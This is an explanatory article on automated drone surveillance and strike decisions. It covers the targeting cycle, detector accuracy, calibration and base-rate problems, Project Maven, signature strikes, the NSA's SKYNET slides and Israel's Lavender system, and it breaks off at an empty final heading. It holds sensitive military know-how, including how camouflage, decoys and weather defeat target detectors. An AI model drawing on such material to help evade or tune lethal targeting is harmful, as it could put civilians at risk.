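# Automated drone surveillance, strike decisions and estimates of civilian harm

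## How drone surveillance feeds a decision to strike

Drone surveillance is the use of uncrewed aircraft, usually fitted with video cameras, to watch people, vehicles and places. The aircraft can stay over one spot for hours, and some also carry missiles or bombs. Armed forces treat drone surveillance as a branch of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and interpretation of information about an area. Drones send video by radio or satellite link to people on the ground, and since about 2017 software has also searched it.

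A person with the proper authority must approve an attack on a particular target, a step called engagement authorisation. That person rarely works from raw video. Analysts and software have already reduced the video to a few claims, for example that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, that it is at certain coordinates, that four civilians live next door and that a small missile would probably not harm them. Some of these claims are numbers, which come from different stages of the process.

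### Planned and time-pressed targeting

The most detailed public account of this process is *Joint Targeting* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the doctrine for all the American services. It divides targeting into two kinds. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff already know about, such as an ammunition depot. Analysts build a file on the target, a board checks it, and planners either schedule the attack or keep the plan ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or come within reach, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. A typical example is a truck that drives out of a garage carrying a launcher.

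Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap, since planners may prepare an attack on a missile unit weeks ahead and still have to find it on the day. The same general intelligence standards apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it. Staff may not have had time to learn who lives nearby.

### One strike from first sighting to damage report

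The Joint Chiefs set out six stages for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned attacks also go through these stages, mostly to confirm earlier decisions. The strike described below and its numbers are invented. An armed group has been firing rockets at a town from launchers mounted on pickup trucks, and a drone is circling the valley the trucks come from.

At the find stage, the drone supplies hours of video of roads, yards and fields. Software compares the frames with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, draws a box round one truck and labels it "vehicle with launcher", with a confidence score of 0.82. This score is the first figure in the chain and applies only to the label. It means an 82% chance that the label is correct only if testers have found that labels scored at 0.82 are correct about 82% of the time. An analyst looks at the box and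 decides whether to pursue the truck now, pass it to the planners, keep watching it or drop it. If the object turns out to be protected, it belongs on the no-strike list.

To fix the target, the crew points the camera at the truck and works out its exact location. Software can line the video up with other data, such as a radar track or a radio signal from the same spot, and refine the coordinates until they are accurate enough for a weapon. A person makes the positive identification, which is the judgement that this is the intended lawful target. The software's label is not enough for that judgement, because recognising a truck, or even a launcher, does not show whom it works for. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, the United States defines a target as something that performs a function for the threat.

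During the track stage, the drone follows the truck to a walled yard beside a house, while software keeps the box on the same vehicle from frame to frame. If the truck passes under a market roof and the crew loses it, they have to repeat the fix stage and perhaps the find stage. The same video shows four people going into the house, which introduces a second figure, the civilian count. This count may cover only the people the camera recorded, or it may include a prediction, based on population data or past habits, of people indoors who can't be seen on camera. An analyst has to decide whether the count is good enough or the drone should watch for longer.

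The stage that the Joint Chiefs call "target" involves the most work. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the lists of protected and restricted places, and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when a force may fire. They match weapons to the target and prepare a collateral-damage estimate for each option. This is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property, and it includes the casualty estimate, which might be 2.4 civilian deaths for a large bomb and 0.6 for a small missile. Each figure is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same strike. Software may have suggested the weapon and calculated the figure. The commander can approve the strike, ask for another option, wait for the truck to leave the yard, or refuse.

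Three rules of the law of war bear on that choice:

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

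The confidence score bears mainly on distinction, while the civilian count and casualty estimate bear mainly on the other two rules. None of the three rules sets a number that a strike must meet.

In the engage stage, someone transmits the order and the crew confirms it. The drone keeps filming and software helps to hold the aim point. The crew keeps checking the video because the Joint Chiefs want identification to continue until the attack is over. If a motorcycle turns into the lane where the strike is planned, its rider is a transient civilian, a passer-by who was not included in any count, and the operator can hold fire until the lane is clear.

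After the strike, the drone films the smoke and wreckage. Software can compare images from before and after, and an analyst judges whether the missile hit, what it damaged and whether to recommend a second strike. The Joint Chiefs describe this "assess" stage as concerning the condition of the target. Whether anyone in the house was hurt is a separate inquiry, and video of the roof is weak evidence of whether they were.

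A single armed drone can carry out all six stages, which the Joint Chiefs note makes coordination and approval much shorter. Software also links the stages, in what Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes as a chain of different algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. If the supposed launcher in the yard is a load of pipes, the strike is a mistake even if the coordinates are exact, the track is unbroken and the choice of missile is sensible.

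### What "risk to life" can mean

People who discuss such strikes often speak of the "risk to life", a phrase that has no standard measure and can refer to several different figures. The Joint Chiefs' term in these stages is "collateral damage estimate". Suppose the small missile would give each of the four people in the house a 15% chance of being killed.

- The risk to one named person is 15%.
- The expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.
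- The chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, if their fates are independent. If they are all in one room and will live or die together, it is only 15%, although the expected number of deaths is still 0.6.
- The expected number of casualties is higher than 0.6 once it includes the badly wounded.
- The number of people exposed is four, which is a count of those in danger and no forecast of harm.
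- The collateral hazard area gives a yes or no: the house lies inside the zone where the risk exceeds a set threshold, or it lies outside.

The phrase can also refer to the risk to other people, such as nearby friendly troops or townspeople whom the next rocket could hit. The confidence score of 0.82 does not measure any of these risks. A commander who hears "the risk is low" therefore needs to ask which figure the speaker means and whose lives it refers to.

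### Software that advises and weapons that select

The software in the invented strike is a decision-support system, which provides labels, figures and recommendations for a person to use in deciding whether to strike. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has switched it on. If the commander had sent such a weapon into the valley, set to hit any launcher within five kilometres, he or she would have approved a type of target, an area and a period of time, but nobody would have approved an attack on this truck in this yard.

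Products sit at various points between the two. Ukrainian companies build drones with onboard recognition software, but every one that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Palantir, the American company behind the best-known targeting software, places its product firmly on the advisory side, saying that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story carried as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That statement does not cover how much checking people do before they approve a target.

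### Project Maven

Palantir's product grew out of a plan to relieve analysts of watching drone video. In the 2010s the US military had far more of it than people to look at it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, complained in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that analysts spent 80% of their time on mundane tasks tied to staring at video. When they noticed something, they usually typed it into a spreadsheet. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded the project on 26 April 2017 by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). According to a Department of Defense news article from that year, the project began with the narrow aim of detecting 38 classes of object, chiefly for the fight against Islamic State.

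Even identifying objects in drone footage proved hard. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Maven, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that an object might take up as few as three pixels. The project's backers had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point cut its categories to two, people and vehicles. Manson adds that the algorithms later improved, notably when the United States was helping Ukraine to locate Russian equipment from 2022. In one case Ukrainian forces hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had pointed it out.

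Google was an early partner in Project Maven. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir took over as the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven". However, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* treats the system as one output of the wider project.

Maven's algorithms were deployed well before that platform became famous. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to date their arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. It also recounts a case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack by helicopters, not a drone. The attack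 killed two men and maimed a third, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Establishing who was in it was a matter for positive identification, and the survivor and the military still disagree about who the men were.

The Maven Smart System now uses much more than video. Manson likens it to "Google Earth for war", a map that shows objects and what the military knows about them. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* lists more than 150 data sources, including drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. On the screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The system also recommends a weapon for each target. Military Times reported in March 2026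 that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, also ranked targets by importance within the system and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Software of this kind is used in every stage from find to target.

Funding for Maven grew as the system took on more functions. A May 2024 contract worth up to $480 million extended it to thousands of users in five combatant commands, the US military's regional and functional headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His memo moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's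 chief AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts. In the 2027 budget request, officials tied a funding increase to that transition (DefenseScoop, 2026).

Use of Maven kept spreading through the autumn. An agreement of 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland signed a deal for it on 27 November, worth about $300 million over five years, while Denmark's military had been told to stop talks about buying it (VietNamNet, *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*). Counts of American users differ too much to be measuring the same thing. In March, Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users and Manson more than 25,000 accounts. But James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September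 (quoted in Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gave Maven its largest test. US forces said they struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Terrill cites defence officials who credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 within 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a figure of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals include strikes by missiles and crewed aircraft, and Manson cautions that the first day's total was not due to AI alone. The totals also don't distinguish targets first flagged on drone video from those that had been on a list for years.

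Claims about the labour saved are even less precise. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned twice as many in two weeks. Tom's Hardware repeats a different comparison, in which about 20 people do the work of a 2,000-person cell from the same war. Both comparisons concern speed. There is less public evidence on accuracy, and it is less favourable. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

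## How software detects and labels objects in aerial imagery

Software that searches aerial video can miss a truck, or it can draw a box round a rock and label it a truck. A single percentage, such as Maven's 60%, may cover both kinds of error or only one, so whether that score is poor depends on what the testers counted. Developers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

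### From video frame to alert

Drone video is a series of still frames, often 30 a second, and most detectors treat each frame as a separate picture. Developers may cut a large frame into overlapping tiles, because shrinking it to fit the software would blur away small objects. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of software that looks for missing people from the air, cut frames of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels into 20 tiles each.

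A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, converts each tile into a coarse grid of numbers in which each cell summarises one patch of the picture. The network uses this grid to generate candidate boxes, usually far more than there are objects. It then computes a raw score in each box for every class it has learned, such as car, truck or person. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the raw score z into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 1.5 becomes 0.82, which is the truck's confidence score in the invented strike.

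Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around objects, so its scores depend on how a new patch compares with those examples. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for any image, including one from a country, season or camera that the examples never covered.

The software usually draws several boxes around the same object, such as a truck. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. It also discards every box that scores below a threshold, which the developer or user sets in advance.

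Tracking then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame. The software predicts where the truck should appear next and searches there for a box of similar size and appearance. A drone's camera also moves, so a parked car slides across the picture and a moving one may seem to stand still. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) separates the camera's movement from the target's by matching features of the scene between frames.

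Finally, a rule turns a track into an alert, for example when the same label has lasted for two seconds. This filters out labels that flicker on and off. But 60 frames with the same label are not 60 independent confirmations, since a load of pipes that looks like a launcher in the first frame will probably look like one in the rest.

### Why aerial pictures are difficult

The basic problem is that most objects appear small in aerial pictures. The validation set of VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures that researchers use to compare detectors, has about 71 labelled objects per picture. According to *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026), 69% of these objects cover less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and 31% cover less than one of 16 by 16.

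Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiG-DETR* how small objects get lost. The network they examined makes one grid cell for every 16 by 16 pixels of the resized picture. A small vehicle may therefore appear in only one or two cells, mixed with the road around it, and later processing may not recover the detail. Their remedy is to magnify parts of the picture before the network converts them into cells. Doubling the width and height of the whole picture would produce four times as many cells and require roughly 16 times as much computation in the part of the network that compares cells with one another.

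A steep camera angle removes the cues that people and software rely on at ground level. From directly above, a person looks like a head and shoulders, and a truck looks like a rectangle. Features that identify a launcher when it is seen from the side, such as the height of its rails, may not be visible.

Some weather and light conditions reduce detection much more than others. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are high-school students, altered pictures from two public search-and-rescue collections to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, rain and muddy floodwater, at three strengths each. They set the threshold of three detectors on clear pictures and kept it the same for the altered ones, as an operator in the field would. In one collection, simulated rain reduced the number of people found by at most 11%. Simulated dim dusk light reduced it to zero for all three detectors in both collections.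 In 300 real night pictures from drones, the software found 2 of the 759 people present. Extra training on darkened pictures recovered some of the loss in simulation, but not in real night pictures.

These misses are hard to notice. An operator can see a misplaced box, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the field is empty or the software has failed to find the people in it, including bystanders. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that fog, too, mainly increases missed detections. Training for bad conditions, using several frames together and adding other kinds of sensor tend to work best, while cleaning up the image helps less.

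Thermal cameras record heat, so they work in the dark, but a detector trained on one thermal dataset may do badly on another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measured this for software that detects flying drones, which appear against an easier background than a street or a wood. On one dataset, the rate of false detections was 3% for a detector trained on the same dataset and reached 76% for one trained on a different dataset.

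In war, people on the ground also try to defeat the software. Snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder Maven, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Foliage and camouflage make the software miss targets, and a good decoy triggers a false alert.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so false alerts lower it. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, so missed targets lower it. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and analysts run a hypothetical detector over it at three thresholds.

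| Threshold | Alerts | Correct | False | Launchers missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 90% | 45% |

The software is the same in every row. An official could call it 90% accurate based on either the first row or the last, by quoting recall for one and precision for the other.

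Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did. In the table, the threshold of 0.5 has the highest F1, at 0.67, compared with 0.45 and 0.60 for the other two. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an armed force may have reason to weight them differently. A low threshold finds more launchers but also produces more false alerts, which waste time if an analyst checks every alert and matter much more if an alert leads quickly to a strike.

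Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If the same region held only 20 launchers, the detector at a threshold of 0.5 would find about 15 of them, but rocks and lorries would still set off 50 false alerts. Precision would drop from 60% to 23% with no change to the software. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a valley with only one.

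False detections add up when the volume of imagery is large. MeriTalk (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), spoke in May 2025 of using AI to help sift through "millions" of detections a day. Even at a very good precision of 95%, 50,000 of every million detections would be false.

### Calibration and the Air Force test

Precision describes a whole group of alerts, but each alert also has its own score, such as the truck's 0.82. The scores are calibrated if they match how often labels with those scores are correct. To check this, testers collect all the labels scored near 0.9, count how many are correct, and repeat the count at 0.8, 0.7 and so on.

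In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data for the problem.

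Suppose the 25% is the share of alerts that were correct, and every alert had a score of 0.9. An analyst who treats the score as a probability would expect 90 of every 100 alerts to be real missiles, but only 25 would be. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 would not remove any of the false alerts, because they also score 0.9.

Testers can correct scores like these. If they find that labels marked 0.9 are right a quarter of the time, they can have the software display 0.25 instead. The detector would be no more accurate, but its users would know to treat each alert as a weak lead. The correction would hold only for that sensor and angle, and calculating it requires labelled pictures taken under those conditions. Such pictures are scarce for military targets. As the Defense One article points out, pictures of pedestrians from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or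 Russian missiles.

Simpson's figures are spoken estimates about one experimental program, and the article does not give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account does not show which change reduced accuracy the most. Still, the scores clearly stayed high after accuracy had collapsed, and an operator who saw only the scores would have had no warning of the drop.

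### What the figures for Maven measured

Maven scored 60% and human analysts 84% in Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Military Times calls the 60% an overall figure, which leaves it unclear what objects the testers used and whether they counted false alerts, missed objects or wrong labels. In the same data, Maven scored below 30% in adverse conditions, which Military Times describes as bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars links a figure below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

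Katrina Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. Scores then rose, but this took time that a force may not have in the first days of a war.

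Manson also explains why it is difficult to compare the software with humans. The Maven team had no baseline for human performance, and its members argued that software could cover far more ground than any person, leaving people to check what it found. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The training labels also had errors. Early volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on them.

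An inaccurate detector can still be useful. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven's software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong in that early period, so a detection alone was weak evidence that anything was there, but it was useful as a prompt for a person to look again.

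More recent official statements contain less detail. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure. DefenseScoop (2024) covered a pilot programme at the agency to standardise how it accredits computer-vision models. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute still put the baseline accuracy of military AI systems in general at 30% to 60%, but she named no new test of Maven.

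Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, takes the opposite view in *Sensing the Threat*, calling computer vision mature and blaming institutions for adopting it too slowly. This claim is about noticing changes in a scene and following objects over time. Pierson sets a harder standard for targeting, because a targeting team may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, while an intelligence analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank. Pierson also writes that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, and that models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete as enemies modify their equipment. Given the retraining since 2022, the 60% is best read as a historical figure, and neither the NGA's page nor Pierson gives a current one.

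### Public benchmarks and unfamiliar places

Public researchers are more open about their methods. They usually report average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A perfect detector scores 100%. Mean average precision is this figure averaged over all classes.

A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the hand-drawn one enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The AP50 score requires an overlap of at least 50%, while VisDrone's main score averages over requirements from 50% to 95%. The same error in position reduces the overlap more for small objects than for large ones. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels is off by 3 pixels both across and down, the overlap is 49/151, or 32%, and the detection counts as a failure. The same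 error on a box of 100 by 100 pixels leaves an overlap of 89%.

*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that a lightweight model called LMF-UAV scores 24.6% on VisDrone by the stricter measure. This shows that small detectors of the kind that could run on a drone are still far from a perfect score, even on ordinary traffic. The score is not the percentage of objects the model finds, and it is not comparable to Maven's 60%.

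The most relevant experiment on how a new region affects detection is in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which had US Army funding. The researchers trained four detectors to find cars in aerial pictures of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on pictures of Utah, where they scored between 53% and 63% on AP50. The researchers then used an image generator to produce artificial pictures of Utah with labelled cars and retrained the detectors on them, which raised the scores to between 69% and 75%. The gains of 6 to 16 points suggest that the unfamiliar surroundings had caused a good part of the errors.

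The change of scene was mild by military standards, since the pictures had the same resolution and the targets were cars in both places. Making the artificial pictures also required real ones from Utah, each labelled as containing a vehicle or not. An army entering a new country would first have to collect similar labelled pictures, as the Americans did in Ukraine. Detectors that look for whatever a user describes in words, without special training, did much worse on the Utah pictures, scoring 9% to 18%.

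Larger and more varied training sets help. *LEVIRDet* (2026) presents a detector trained on a dataset with 159 categories and on the order of a million labels. On one benchmark it had not trained on, it scored 54.6%, compared with 37.0% for the next-best detector. The remaining losses are harder to explain. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing aerial benchmarks can't separate the causes, partly because their images cluster in certain places and periods.

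Even a high benchmark score leaves much unknown about how a detector would perform in combat. VisDrone's video collection has ten classes, including pedestrian, bicycle, van, bus and awning-tricycle, but no weapons. A score on those classes does not measure how often a detector would confuse a launcher with a load of pipes, and class labels like these cannot establish whether a detected person is hostile. Standard scoring also takes no account of consequences, so it penalises a detector no more for labelling an ambulance as a military truck than for labelling a van as a car.

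The people and drivers in such collections also have no reason to hide from the camera. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. This is a developer's estimate from the front, and no published test supports it, but he had a commercial reason to give a higher number. He thinks the technique works better in massive offensives, when the targets are in the open.

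## How a person or vehicle is judged to be a threat

A detector can correctly label a truck without identifying whose it is. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which tested public software on military imagery, merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class so that it could use models trained on civilian pictures. Analysts or software judge separately, from other evidence, whether a vehicle or person is hostile. The result is usually a label, or a score with a cut-off that someone has chosen.

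### What counts as evidence of a threat

Some evidence directly shows what makes a person a lawful target, such as video of someone moving munitions for an armed group. More often, analysts rely on features that only tend to go together with being a fighter, which *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls proxy features. Even a uniform is a proxy, since soldiers are targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, but it is a nearly perfect sign of membership where armies enforce uniforms.

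Armed groups that live among civilians seldom wear uniforms, so analysts rely on weaker signs, all of which can have innocent explanations. A visible rifle is one sign, but farmers and guards in many rural areas also carry rifles. Movement is another. GCN (2018) describes an example from DARPA, the US military research agency, in which a sensor picks out someone crossing a street towards a base, away from the usual pedestrian paths. Phone data can show whom people contact, where they travel and how often they change handsets. Over weeks, analysts use video and phone data to build up a "pattern of life", which includes details such as where a man sleeps and who visits him.

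Software can combine many weak signs into one score. In an invented example from Wolf, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of being a fighter. If one sign is missing, the probability might fall to 80% or 75%, depending on which one. A sign can also be strong evidence that someone is not a fighter. Being female, for example, might cut the probability to 0.1%.

Someone then has to choose the cut-off, which involves the same trade-off as setting a detector's threshold. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who match a profile completely are fighters, but requiring a complete match would miss half of all fighters.

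An alternative is to define "hostile" with a rule. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) does this for aircraft, classifying a military helicopter as hostile if it is attacking and non-hostile otherwise. The rule is clear, but other software still has to determine whether the helicopter is attacking. People on foot are harder to classify because their appearance reveals much less than an aircraft's type does. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015) proposed a neural network for the task but acknowledged that behaviour can't be sorted cleanly into hostile and not hostile.

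General-purpose AI models can also explain their labels, but the explanations may be worthless. In a simulation in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small models from 2025 judged pictures of approaching drones, and each misjudged at least one civilian drone. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one "antagonistic", citing its clear quadcopter design with propeller guards, which are common on hobby drones.

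### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker chooses targets by how they behave, without knowing who they are. The United States used such strikes in Pakistan from about 2008 and later in Yemen, alongside "personality strikes" on named people. A signature might be a group of armed men driving towards the Afghan border, or people training at a suspected camp.

The law of war does not require an attacker to know an enemy's name, and soldiers in ordinary battles rarely do. The dispute is therefore about how strongly a signature, or pattern of behaviour, indicates that someone is a fighter. A man firing a mortar is taking part in the fighting, but a man of fighting age who spends time with known militants may be a fighter, a relative or a shopkeeper. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were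 too lax. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

On 17 March 2011, missiles from a drone killed about 40 people at an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, Pakistan. American officials maintained that they were militants, while residents and Pakistani officials said that most were elders and others attending a jirga, a tribal council, to settle a dispute over a mine. Some militants may have been present, but a gathering of men, some of them armed, could be either a militant meeting or a jirga.

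The US government has never published a full list of its signatures or an error rate for them, so outsiders can't calculate how often they correctly identified a threat.

### Why rare fighters produce many false flags

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls when fighters are rare, as it did for the detector when launchers were rare. If software scores 1,000,000 people, flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, its precision depends on how many of those people are fighters.

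| Fighters per 1,000,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

Suppose software assesses a million people, 10,000 of whom are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. It would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. An official could truthfully say that the software clears 99% of civilians, although more than half of the people it flags are civilians. To know the software's precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, a commander needs to know roughly how many fighters there are, which intelligence staff are often still trying to find out.

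People tend to look at the low error rate and forget how rare the target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a search for malicious computer commands produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected. They still preferred extra alarms to missed attacks, because analysts could sift through the alarms. That preference is sensible only when someone checks the alarms before anyone acts on them.

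*Skynet Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of leaked 2012 slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic communications, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. Analysts had phone records for seven known couriers. They trained a classifier on six of them and 100,000 random phones, tested whether it could pick out the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) estimates that about 99,000 people could be wrongly flagged at that rate.

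The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers. This cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008%, which still meant wrongly flagging about 4,400 phones. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, a number chosen here only for illustration, the improved classifier would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* goes well beyond the evidence in the slides, which do not connect any score with a strike. A commentary reposted on cur.at makes the better point that this was an experiment, and the NSA's analysts called their results preliminary. A list like this can be a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, but it would be a terrible way to choose whom to attack.

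### Lavender

Israel reportedly did use scores of this kind to choose people to attack after the Hamas-led assault of 7 October 2023. Hamas, which governed Gaza, has both a military wing and a civil administration. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Most of the strikes it describes appear to have been bombings by crewed aircraft, but software can classify people in the same way for a drone strike.

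According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone above the cut-off became a potential target. The officers did not list all the characteristics, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and suggests some, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

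A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that superiors pressed for more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that this number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition included police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. The widely quoted 10% error rate comes from this check and is the share of flags that were wrong. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 would have been flagged wrongly, or roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. So a classifier can be wrong in 10% of its flags and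 still leave more than 99.8% of civilians unflagged.

There are good reasons to doubt that it held. The army kept changing the cut-off, and a check at one setting does not cover a lower one. The check also reportedly concerned affiliation with Hamas, a wider category than membership of its military wing. One officer called that boundary vague and asked whether unpaid helpers or people who had left counted. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since it would be only three or four percentage points for a sample of 300.

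B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The strike would then hit the man now carrying the phone, even if the classifier had correctly identified its original owner as a Hamas member.

### The Israeli military's account

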